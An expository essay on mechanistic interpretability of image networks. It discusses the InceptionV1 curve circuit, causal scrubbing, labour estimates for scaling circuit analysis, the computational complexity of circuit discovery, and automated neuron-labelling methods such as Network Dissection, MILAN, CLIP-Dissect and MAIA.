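Casper's objection that it is easy to find a subnetwork that does something recognisable rests on work by Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They took large image classifiers with random weights, gave each weight a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and switched off the rest. They used gradient descent on labelled photographs to adjust the scores, but never the weights. In a Wide ResNet-50, this produced a subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights that classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same share as a conventionally trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights.

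The search used the labelled training images to choose which weights to keep, so the network did not "already know" how to classify photographs. There are about $2^{61{,}000{,}000}$ ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights, which means this choice can store up to 61 million bits, or about 7.6 megabytes. *Slot Machines* (2021) gives a similar result for networks whose weights are each selected from a few fixed random values. With eight options per connection, a small network beat its conventionally trained counterpart on one benchmark.

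If a researcher searches a network for a subnetwork that performs some task and finds one, that is weak evidence that the network performs the task that way, because the search may have built the circuit instead of discovering it. This is a serious problem for circuits that a program extracts by pruning. A sensible control would be to run the same search on an untrained network of the same shape and see whether it finds an equally good circuit.

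The objection mostly does not apply to the curve circuit, because the team did not choose weights by how well they detected curves. Nothing in Ramanujan and colleagues' procedure would make the weights form arcs that match each neuron's preferred angle. Their result matters more for the one-off circuits in *Zoom In*.

### What a stricter test would require of a curve detector

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a general test for accounts of how a network works. The researcher first writes down which parts of the network matter and what each one represents, then makes the changes that the account implies should make no difference. If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, the researcher replaces its activity with its activity on another input chosen at random. If a part is supposed to represent some property, the replacement can come from any input with the same property.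 The researcher makes all these replacements at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood prefers swapping in a part's activity from another input to setting that activity to zero, which can put the network in a state it never otherwise enters. The swapped activity is one the part does produce, but it no longer depends on the current input.

Here is what the test would involve for neuron 3b:379. Start with the claim that its response depends only on the early curve and line detectors in the layer below. For each image patch, keep the output of those detectors and replace the output of every other neuron in that layer with its output on a random patch. Treat the neuron's total input as a simple sum $a=c+r$, where $c$ comes from the curve and line detectors and $r$ from everything else. Swapping $r$ for an independent draw causes an average squared error of $2\sigma_r^2$,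 where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of $r$. Swapping the entire total would cause an error of $2\sigma_a^2$. The share of the neuron's behaviour that survives is therefore

$$1-\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_a^2}.$$

An account can score 90% only if the standard deviation of the inputs it neglects is less than a third of the total's, $\sigma_a$. Suppose $\sigma_a$ is 100 and the account leaves out 150 neurons, each contributing independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. Together they have a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{150}\approx 61$, and the score falls to about 63%. The account would then miss over a third of the neuron's variance, even if the main weights formed a perfect arc. This could happen with the long tail of small weights that the curve team could not explain.

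A more ambitious version would test the claim that the early detectors matter only through the angle of the line at each position. The researcher would also have to swap each early detector's output for its output on another patch with a line at the same angle. Redwood's method allows swaps only between inputs that match exactly, and photographs rarely do, so computer-drawn curves would be a better source of replacements. The score would probably fall, because the detectors also respond to other features, such as the line's sharpness.

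Scores fell in the same way when Redwood tried the method on small language-type networks, though the explanations would have looked plausible without scores. For a network that judges whether brackets balance, partial explanations preserved 88% and 84% of performance, while the full explanation, which made more specific claims, preserved 72%. For a mechanism that continues a repeated phrase, the first explanation preserved only 35%, and revisions raised that to 86%.

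The method has no agreed pass mark, and a good score does not guarantee a good explanation. An account in which the whole network is relevant passes trivially, because it allows no swaps. The test also cannot separate properties that always occur together, so an account that mixes up dog fur and dogs' faces might pass if every test image with one also contains the other. Drawn images would help here too, because the researcher can vary one property at a time.

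Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote in a review posted under the original article that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He did not think anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and he now prefers to judge methods by whether they help with some further task. His scepticism is based on small language-type networks, not vision circuits, and an account of the ten curve neurons might do better because there are so few of them.

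Geiger (2025) has since tried to unify such tests, treating causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders as cases of one theory, causal abstraction, in which an explanation can be faithful to a degree. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* mentions that researchers had already applied an earlier form of the theory to computer vision. Researchers still disagree about what the interventions prove, especially interventions that change a direction spanning several neurons. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded to the charge that such experiments can create illusions, and argued that the charge relies on a definition of "illusion" that would also rule out good explanations. The same issue would arise for InceptionV1 if someone edited the car signal that the network spreads across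 its dog neurons.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied the 2020 standard in a more practical form. They edited the prompts given to language models and checked whether AI agents could predict how the models' behaviour would change. Agents with tools that read the models' internal activity predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The tools and models differ from those in the vision work, so the result is not evidence against the curve circuit. But predictions about edited weights should also be compared with those of a reader who never looks inside the network, since someone may guess correctly about cars and wheels just from knowing about cars.

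## Hours of labour and the arithmetic of scale

Researchers have to write an account of a circuit before they can test it. In the vision work they did this by hand, and critics doubt that people could ever do so for a large modern network. The team recorded its time only loosely, but its remarks allow a rough estimate of the hours spent.

### What the vision work cost

In the opening essay, Olah and colleagues mention "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons" in total. At 2,000 working hours a year, that could be anywhere from one person-year to about five. A total of 5,000 hours would average half an hour for each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons.

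The times behind that average range from a few minutes for many neurons to months for the ten curve detectors. Those months are hard to convert into labour because several people contributed while doing other work. The estimates below assume that the curve circuit took one person three months of full-time work, which may well be too low.

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He thought the worry about scale was very reasonable and called it "the main downside of circuits".

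### Multiplying it up

Suppose a language model has 200 billion parameters, and people can take it apart into pieces the size of the curve circuit. The labour is then

$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000}\times 0.25=4{,}000{,}000\times 0.25=1{,}000{,}000\ \text{person-years}.$$

Explaining the language model would take a thousand people a thousand years. Olah's main reply was that networks contain repeated structure, as the curve circuit does. Its symmetries reduce the amount to explain about fiftyfold. The same reduction for the language model would leave 20,000 person-years of work, or twenty years for a thousand people.

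But this calculation counts the saving twice. The curve circuit took three months with the help of its symmetries. Without them, a circuit of that size would take fifty times as long at the same pace, about twelve years, and the language model would take 50 million person-years. The figure of one million is therefore right only if every piece of the model repeats itself as much as the curve circuit does. To get down to 20,000, the pieces would also have to be copies of one another, in sets of about fifty.

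InceptionV1 is about 29,000 times smaller, with 6.8 million weights. The table gives the labour for the whole network under different assumptions.

| What people do | How many times | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Look at each neuron for one minute | 10,000 | 0.08 |
| Study each neuron for half an hour | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Spend three months on every 50,000 weights | 136 | 34 |
| Spend three months on every family of ten neurons | 1,000 | 250 |
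| Spend three months on every neuron | 10,000 | 2,500 |

Distill's introduction to the Circuits thread described 10,000 neurons as a number "that a group effort could attack". Most of these figures support this, since ten people could finish 34 person-years of work in less than four years. But the highest figure is about 30,000 times the lowest, so the choice of assumption matters as much as the difference in size between InceptionV1 and the language model.

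The result depends mostly on how thorough an account has to be, but also on how much one study helps the next. The estimate by families is probably too high, because the three months on curves included working out the lines and edges that feed them, and other families in the same layer use many of the same inputs. The team also had to invent some of its methods. But curves are among the easier things the network detects, and the estimate by weights assumes that a piece from the deepest layers would take no longer.

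### Rotated copies

The fiftyfold saving depends on a pattern that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. Equivariance means that transforming the input has the same effect as rearranging the neurons. Let $x$ be an image patch, $f(x)$ the list of responses of the ten curve detectors, and $g$ a rotation by the angle between one detector and the next. Then, approximately,

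$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x).$$

On the left, $g$ turns the picture, and on the right it moves each response one place along the list, so the neuron for the next angle fires as strongly as its neighbour did before.

The weights have the same symmetry. Ten early curve detectors and ten later ones have 100 grids of weights between them. If only the difference in angle matters, those 100 grids are rotated versions of just ten, and understanding those ten is enough to understand them all. The team compared this to reading a computer program and finding the same function in many places.

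Other families vary by size or colour. Circle detectors, for example, range from small ones in early layers to large ones in later layers. But rotated copies become less common in the middle of the network, where families are usually mirrored pairs, such as dog snouts facing left and right. The four grids of weights between two mirrored pairs reduce to two. The saving for a pair of families thus falls from tenfold to twofold in the layers where neurons become harder to interpret.

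Finding the copies also took the team a lot of work, and the copies may not be exact. Olah and colleagues warned that one neuron in a family might be wired slightly differently or have a small exception, so treating it as a copy could leave gaps. These differences matter little to someone who wants to know how the network usually detects curves, but an auditor looking for rare faults would need to find them.

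It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The symmetries that saved so much work on curves come from the geometry of images, and text has no angles. Olah hoped more generally that networks contain recurring patterns of many kinds, but he granted that some of them save little effort. One of these is the "union", in which a neuron responds to either of two cases that earlier neurons detect separately.

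Engineers could also build the repetition into a network. The team trained a network on ImageNet in which half of the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies, and found counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. The team had predicted this, so the result supports its interpretation of the original families. A network like this should take less work to understand, because a person would know from the start which neurons are copies. However, the team had not tried to tune the network and called its accuracy "abysmal", so the experiment does not show how much the design itself would reduce performance.

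### Shared catalogues, larger structures and more people

If the same features form in every network, as the essay's third claim holds, people could study them once and reuse the results. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features. This would help most with a series of similar models. If 90% of the features in a new version already had entries, the work of explaining it would fall to a tenth, plus the time needed to check that the entries still apply. Olah and colleagues note that such checks are needed, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies can respond very similarly without being the same feature.

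A catalogue helps much less with a network far larger than any that people have studied. If someone explained all 6.8 million weights of InceptionV1, and every one had an exact counterpart in the 200-billion-parameter model, the explanations would cover about 0.003% of the larger model. The claim that such counterparts exist also rests on only a few simple detectors from early layers.

Olah thought it more promising to study larger structures, just as a doctor treating a heart patient doesn't need to examine the foot. Neurons with similar jobs cluster together, and in some places all the weights follow one systematic pattern. For example, the newsletter Dynamically Typed notes that layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 splits into four parallel branches, and all 30 curve-related features that the team studied in that layer are in one branch. If researchers could locate the part of a language model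 that handles social reasoning, they could examine it closely for signs of manipulation and ignore the part that recognises fruit.

If 1% of the 200 billion parameters mattered for a given danger, the labour would fall from a million person-years to 10,000. But the team learned that the curve features share a branch only after sorting the neurons one by one. To save that labour, someone would have to find the right region before knowing what its neurons do, and then show that nothing relevant lies outside it. In 2021 this was a hope, which Olah presented as one possible future for the field.

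He also suggested hiring more people. When high-stakes systems depend on neural networks, he told 80,000 Hours, having 1,000 people audit them does "not seem entirely crazy", given how many already work on internet security. His interviewer asked why not 10,000 or 100,000. Even 100,000 people would need ten years to do a million person-years of work, and the model would be obsolete long before they finished. A large industry could supply the labour needed for InceptionV1 or for 1% of a large model. The supply of trained people was a separate obstacle. *Curve Circuits* reported that more than 600 people had joined the project's chat channel by January 2021, but the article had only six authors.

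The curve team also responded to readers alarmed that ten neurons had taken months. It said that a neuron family's main function is usually clear at a glance, and that it had understood the basics of the curve detectors when it first saw them and spent the remaining months on detail. At a minute per neuron, a person could go through InceptionV1 in about a month.

A quick look was right about the curves, but the high-low frequency detectors confused the team at first. Neuron 406 in mixed4a looked like a curve detector but wasn't one, and the Tübingen volunteers did badly on images that excited a neuron less than its strongest examples. Errors also accumulate when labels are used to read circuits. If 80% of quick labels are right and a circuit involves five neurons, the chance that all five labels are right is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Quick looks are a fast way to produce hypotheses, and most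 of the labour in the table's larger figures goes into checking them.

### Could a huge model have a short explanation?

All these replies assume that enough labour would produce a usable explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt it, because a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte, while the model's weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

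Almost no one-terabyte file has an exact one-kilobyte description, whatever language is used. One kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are about $2^{8{,}000}$ different descriptions of that length, while a one-terabyte file can take $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ forms. But a trained model's weights are not an arbitrary file, and an explanation of the model's behaviour need not reproduce every weight.

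The curve circuit is a useful test case because Olah and Cammarata compressed it. A small Python program generated all 50,000 of its weights, which take up 200 kilobytes at four bytes each. So at least one part of a network has a description much shorter than its weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott's inference that the network could then be simpler is partly right here, since a network with built-in rotations can store one copy where an ordinary convolutional network has to store every rotated copy separately. This does not undermine the circuits programme.

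But the handwritten neurons lacked the originals' robustness to colour and texture, the kind of loss Hendrycks and Hiscott predict. They argue that much of a model's size goes into handling cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in these cases. An explanation of the main mechanism that omits them could be true but inadequate for safety work.

Defenders can reply that nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind. Engineers find and fix faults in an operating system by looking up the relevant code, though none of them remembers all of it. Suppose the explanation of a one-terabyte model filled 10 gigabytes of plain text, a hundredth of the model's size. At six bytes a word and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 56 working years to read it. A team could use an explanation of that length if it had an index good enough to help them find dangers they did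 not already know about.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described weaker goals that don't require a short explanation of everything. If full understanding proves impossible, researchers might still understand one slice of a model, such as whether it is being manipulative. Failing that, they might catch problems some of the time, which would give developers a chance to start again and society a sense of how common such problems are.

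Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracing every molecule. They favour looking for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, partly because a model often keeps most of its behaviour when engineers remove whole layers. This is closer to Olah's interest in larger structures than the tone of the debate suggests, but they disagree with him about whether the large-scale picture must be built on understood circuits. Olah thought it must, because networks are easy to misread and a small circuit can be checked almost like a piece of mathematics.

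### Explaining one ability at a time

The Chinchilla study that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against circuit analysis tested the method at scale. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They chose this ability because smaller models lack it. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, while the 70-billion version scored 68%.

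Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, which move information between words, and one block of ordinary neurons, for a total of 5,200 components. Apart from a scaling step, the model's final score for each answer letter is the sum of what the components contribute, so the researchers could calculate every component's direct contribution at once. They found that 45 components, 32 heads and 13 blocks, supplied 80% of the total direct contribution toward the right letter. They then replaced the activity of these components with their activity on a question that had a different answer, and found that the 45 together accounted for almost all of the model's performance.

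Earlier work had found a similar circuit in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Chinchilla is about 600 times larger, and the same techniques for locating the important parts still worked. Understanding those parts was harder. Some heads seemed to track something like "the nth item in a list", but this only partly explained their behaviour when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects overall, and they had no satisfying explanation for this. They did not study the inside of the blocks of neurons or how the model knows which answer is correct.

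Months of work was a lot for a partial account of the last steps of one narrow skill, but the labour did not grow 600-fold with the model. The estimate of a million person-years counts labour for every weight, whereas the labour in this kind of study depends on how many questions researchers choose to ask. However, a model has a great many abilities, and nobody knows in advance which of them are dangerous. Its parts are also densely connected. Each head can pass information directly to every head in any later layer, which makes nearly 13 million such pairs in Chinchilla.

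Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing further reduced the labour needed to answer a single question. Its tools draw a diagram of the features behind one response. The company reported that people still needed a few hours to understand each diagram, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the diagrams captured only a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours each, one person could work through about 670 prompts a year. Suppose those prompts were a random sample of what users send, and that a diagram always reveals a certain fault when it is present. If none of the diagrams showed the fault, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about one prompt in 220. A model that answers millions of prompts a day could still give thousands of faulty answers.

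### Handing the work to a computer

In 2021 Olah called automation "a good fallback" but not his favourite option. He preferred human understanding partly as a matter of taste. He was also nervous that the proposals combined immature ideas about controlling AI systems with immature ideas about circuits, and so could fail in many places. Casper thought that automating the invention of hypotheses was the only hope for analysing large networks this way. He called it the only type of mechanistic interpretability that the AI safety community should prioritise at that point, though he wanted exploratory work to continue. One reader of his argument suggested the looser goal of sharing the work between programs and people so that human labour grows much more slowly than the network. If labour grew only with the logarithm of the number of weights, going from InceptionV1 to a 200-billion-parameter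 model would raise it by about 65%, from 34 person-years to 56.

Searching for circuits by computer also scales badly, because a network with $n$ components has $2^n$ possible subnetworks. Counting Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and blocks as components gives about $10^{1{,}565}$ candidates, far too many to try one by one. Algorithms for many other problems avoid checking most of the candidates, so theorists have asked whether such an algorithm exists for this one.

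In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to find circuits in simple layered networks, of a kind that also forms part of language models. They formally defined the problems researchers try to solve, such as finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a given behaviour. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems, and no such method is known. Some are harder still, and even finding a circuit close to the smallest is hard in general.

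These statements concern the worst case. Companies solve NP-hard scheduling and routing problems every day because real cases have structure that the worst cases lack, and the trained networks that people have studied also have a lot of structure. The curve team also never looked for the smallest possible circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier problems that are still useful to solve. One is finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron that it cannot do without. If neurons are deleted from the whole network in a fixed order until none are left, at some point a single deletion breaks the behaviour. By repeatedly testing the midpoint between a stage that works and one that fails, a program can find such a deletion among 10,000 neurons in about 14 tests. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that play no part, so a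 person would have more to read than in the smallest circuit.

Earlier theoretical results sound more discouraging. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) places its problems in a class that theorists believe is harder than NP. It also defines a "degenerate circuit", a set of neurons that can produce the same behaviour as the whole network when the others are silent. A network can have several, so a program that finds one has not necessarily found the one the network normally uses. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) links reverse engineering to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can answer every question about what other programs do. Reverse engineering is undecidable under certain assumptions, but the paper also identifies standard systems where it succeeds. The undecidability does not apply to InceptionV1,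 which handles every image in the same fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible images. A program could in principle check them all, but each image has 150,528 colour values, so there are far too many to check in practice.

For methods that people actually run, the practical limit is computing time. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the cost of its method, CircuitLasso, as proportional to

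$$\frac{M\,L(L-1)\,d^2}{2\sqrt{\epsilon}},$$

where $L$ is the number of places in the model that the method compares, $d$ the number of neurons at each, $M$ the number of examples and $\epsilon$ the error it tolerates. The factor $L(L-1)/2$ counts the pairs of places. With ten places there are 45 pairs, and with 80 there are 3,160. Doubling the number of neurons at each place quadruples the cost. That is steep, but a company can buy more computing time far more easily than it can find another million person-years of skilled labour.

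## Automated labelling, scoring and circuit-finding

Programs can now do each of the jobs the circuits team did by hand: naming neurons, testing whether the names fit, and tracing the connections behind a single answer. A program can go through a whole network, so nobody has to choose which neurons to show, and it is practical to run on networks far larger than InceptionV1. These advantages matter little if the results are wrong, and researchers have found many errors.

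### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

The best-known early labelling method is three years older than the Circuits thread. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from Broden, a collection of photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues generated the colour labels, giving every pixel one of eleven colour names. The program runs these photographs through a network and finds, for each neuron, the threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Everything above the threshold counts as the neuron's active area, which the program compares with 1,197 concepts. If $M_k(x)$ is the active area of neuron $k$ in photograph $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled as concept $c$, the score is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers:

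$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The neuron takes the label of its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's active area covers 1,000 pixels across the whole collection, people marked 4,000 pixels as "dog", and 300 pixels are in both. The score is 300/4,700, or about 0.064, so the program labels the neuron a dog detector although 70% of its active area shows something else. Fixing the active area at 0.5% of pixels also limits which concepts can match. If a concept covers 20% of the pixels, even a neuron active only within that concept scores about 0.5/20, or 0.025, and never gets the label.

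Bau and colleagues also merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top" versions of the same part, so a program using their vocabulary could not distinguish InceptionV1's left-facing dog-head neurons from its right-facing ones. A neuron that detects something missing from the vocabulary scores badly, however clear its meaning, or gets the nearest available label. For example, the method matched a whisker detector to cats.

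To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online raters the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron in a version of AlexNet trained to classify places. They considered only the 882 of 1,376 neurons for which raters agreed with an earlier human description. Raters accepted the program's label for 37% of these neurons in the first layer and 71% in the last, and accepted the human descriptions for 82% and 91%. If the excluded neurons count as failures, the program gave an acceptable label to about 37% of all 1,376 neurons.

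The same study gives good evidence for the circuits team's practice of starting with neurons. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit mixed all 256 old ones. The rotation doesn't change how well the network classifies photographs, because the next step can undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. That number would have stayed about the same if all directions were equally meaningful.

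A match between a neuron and its label does not show that the network uses the neuron as the label suggests. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection and says that testing for use would require removing the neuron and seeing what changes. The 2020 experiments on recognising ski resorts and other places did this for one layer of a place classifier, but labelling programs do not do it routinely.

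### Labels in plain language

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase instead of choosing from a list. Its developers took the 15 images that most excited each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, highlighted the active regions, and asked three people per neuron what the regions had in common. They trained one model to predict what a person would write about a given set of regions $E$, and another to predict how common a description $d$ is for neurons in general. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

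$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.2. The second term favours specific descriptions over those that would suit almost any neuron. Suppose the first model gives "animals" a probability of 10% and "dog faces" 8%, and the second gives them 5% and 0.2%. The first model alone would choose "animals". With the second term, "dog faces" wins, by −1.28 to −1.70.

MILAN's developers tested it on networks held back from training. Its descriptions for AlexNet scored 0.38 against human ones, where 1 means that two texts match in meaning, and Network Dissection's labels scored 0.24. But MILAN sometimes failed badly on things that were rare in its training data. It described one neuron as detecting "noodle dishes", though people said the neuron responded to yellow and green animals, food and instruments. It described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns".

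The developers also used the labels to study which neurons matter. They labelled every neuron in ResNet-18, removed neurons in an order set by their descriptions, and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words, such as one for dog faces and cupcakes, reduced accuracy substantially less than removing neurons at random. These mixed neurons were most common in late layers. The result somewhat helps the circuits team's case, because it suggests that mixed neurons contributed less to this network's accuracy than the average neuron did, but it depends on MILAN's descriptions being right.

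In a second experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on photographs of ten categories, half of them with the category's name printed in a corner. Accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with a random name in the corner, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.1 points when they did not use the misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to delete.

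MILAN needs thousands of human descriptions, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that this limits its use on tasks beyond its own dataset. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for them by using CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions. The procedure has three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large collection.
2. The program records the neuron's average activity on each of those images.
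3. It gives the neuron the word whose scores best match the neuron's pattern of activity.

The last step depends heavily on how the program measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of ResNet-50, whose right labels are the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The program chose the right name for only 15.9% of neurons when it compared the two patterns over all images using cosine similarity, but for 95.0% when it used a rule based on the 100 images that activated each neuron most. Output neurons are the easiest case. In the hidden layers, Oikarinen and Weng judged the label a good match for 65.5% of 500 random neurons (95% interval about 61% to 70%).

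CLIP-Dissect labelled nearly 4,000 neurons across five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. This almost eliminates the labour of naming neurons, but the labels are wrong about a third of the time. Oikarinen and Weng note that the method ignores where in the image a neuron fires, which makes simple, local patterns harder to detect, and that it sometimes gives neurons that respond to such patterns too high-level a label. The hand analysis did best on curves and lines, which are patterns of this kind.

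They also took a small step toward labelling weights. In ResNet-50's last layer, neurons with larger weights between them tended to have more similar labels, but the correlation over all two million weights was only 0.12, so the labels predict most individual weights poorly.

### Agents that run their own experiments

All of these programs look at a fixed set of images once. A researcher who suspects that a neuron detects bow ties would look for bow ties in other settings, or remove the tie from a picture and see whether the neuron still fires. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built a system called MAIA to run this kind of test. It gives GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, a set of tools. MAIA writes short programs that fetch the 15 ImageNet images that excite a neuron most, generate new images from a description,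 or edit existing ones. It uses the results to revise its hypothesis and repeats the process until it settles on a label. To limit confirmation bias, it can have a separate copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, describe an image.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 random neurons from each of three networks. Each neuron had labels from MAIA and MILAN, and a quarter also had labels from human experts who had used the same tools as MAIA. A language model turned each label into descriptions of seven images that should excite the neuron and seven that should not. A second copy of the model then chose the descriptions that best and least fitted each label from the pool of all these descriptions. An image generator drew the chosen images, and the researchers measured the neuron's response to them. Images chosen for MAIA's labels excited the neurons more than those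 chosen for MILAN's in all three networks, and often as much as those chosen for the experts' labels.

MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirming its own guesses and drawing conclusions from too few images. Around the same time, MIT CSAIL, where most of the team worked, tested similar agents on FIND, a benchmark of functions with known behaviour. The agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately, according to the lab's article *AI agents help explain other AI systems*. Both results come from models that AI companies have long since replaced, so they are poor evidence of what agents can do now. Later versions include OpenMAIA (2025), which uses open-source models, and *LINE* (2026), which has a language model refine its explanations of vision neurons over several rounds.

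### Does the label predict the neuron?

A label can fit the images that excite a neuron most and still describe the neuron badly. Researchers check for this by asking someone who has only the label to predict the neuron's activity on other inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces the standard automatic version to a 2023 OpenAI study of language models. In that study, GPT-4 wrote the explanation, and the researchers scored it by having GPT-4 simulate the neuron from the explanation alone. Delphi, a 2024 system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by asking the simpler question of whether a feature is active in a given example.

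The usual score is the correlation between the neuron's activity $a_i$ on each input and the prediction $c_i$:

$$\rho=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviations. Take a neuron that fires at strength 10 on 10 of 1,000 images, all of them showing dog faces, and stays silent on the rest. If 90 other images also show dog faces, the label "dog faces" fits every image that excites the neuron, but the correlation is only 0.30. The label misses whatever distinguishes those 10 dogs from the other 90.

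Automatic scores also have flaws. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) had a model rate how well each piece of a text matched a neuron's explanation, then correlated the ratings, about 280,000 for 400 neurons, with the neurons' activity. Its main finding is that the data for such evaluations contain structural shortcuts, so a score can be high for reasons other than the explanation. Vision adds another problem when the model writing the explanations cannot see the images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a language model explained each feature of an image network using only captions of small patches, each with an activation from 0 to 10, so it could not name anything the captions left out.

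Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used people to make the predictions. Earlier human checks, including the one for Network Dissection, had shown raters only the images that activated a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 100 neurons at random from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Two online workers looked at 90 images per neuron and marked those that matched the label.

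Workers made mistakes about 13% of the time, so most of their positive marks are wrong when a concept is rare. If 1% of images show a lizard, one worker will mark about 15 false lizards for each real one. Even when two workers both mark a lizard, the chance that it is real is only about 31%. The researchers therefore showed workers mainly the images most likely to be informative, corrected for this selection, and combined the workers' marks with a model's estimate. This reduced the cost of the study from about $108,000 to $720.

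| Method | How it finds a label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Chooses the concept that best fits the neuron's whole range of activity | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Chooses the word that best fits the strongest images | 0.160 |
| MAIA | Runs experiments with a language-model agent | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Chooses the category that the neuron best separates from the others | 0.122 |
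| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the strongest images | 0.120 |

Even the best method's labels, with a correlation of 0.195, accounted for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity. The two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think these two methods' descriptions were too specific to cover weaker activity and varied more in quality from neuron to neuron. MAIA cost $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the transformer's. At those prices, labelling InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons would cost between $6,500 and $11,600.

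Bad labelling is only part of the reason for the low figures. Each method had to give a single concept, but many neurons in late layers respond to several. In a separate automatic test on ResNet-50, one version of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of about four. Non-expert workers may also favour simple labels. Even so, the selection complaint is strongest in these late layers, where a one-line label for a random neuron predicts very little.

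### A score that replaces human subjects

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues released more than 130,000 responses from the Tübingen group's forced-choice tests, hoping that someone would learn to predict the results automatically. They tried two simple predictors, whether a neuron's activity is concentrated in one spot and whether the neuron fires rarely, but neither worked.

A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the person with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ be the reference images that excite the neuron and $E^-$ those that excite it least, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a photograph $q$ and a set $E$. The test pairs a new photograph $q^+$ that excites the neuron with another, $q^-$, that does not. The estimated chance of choosing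 correctly is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

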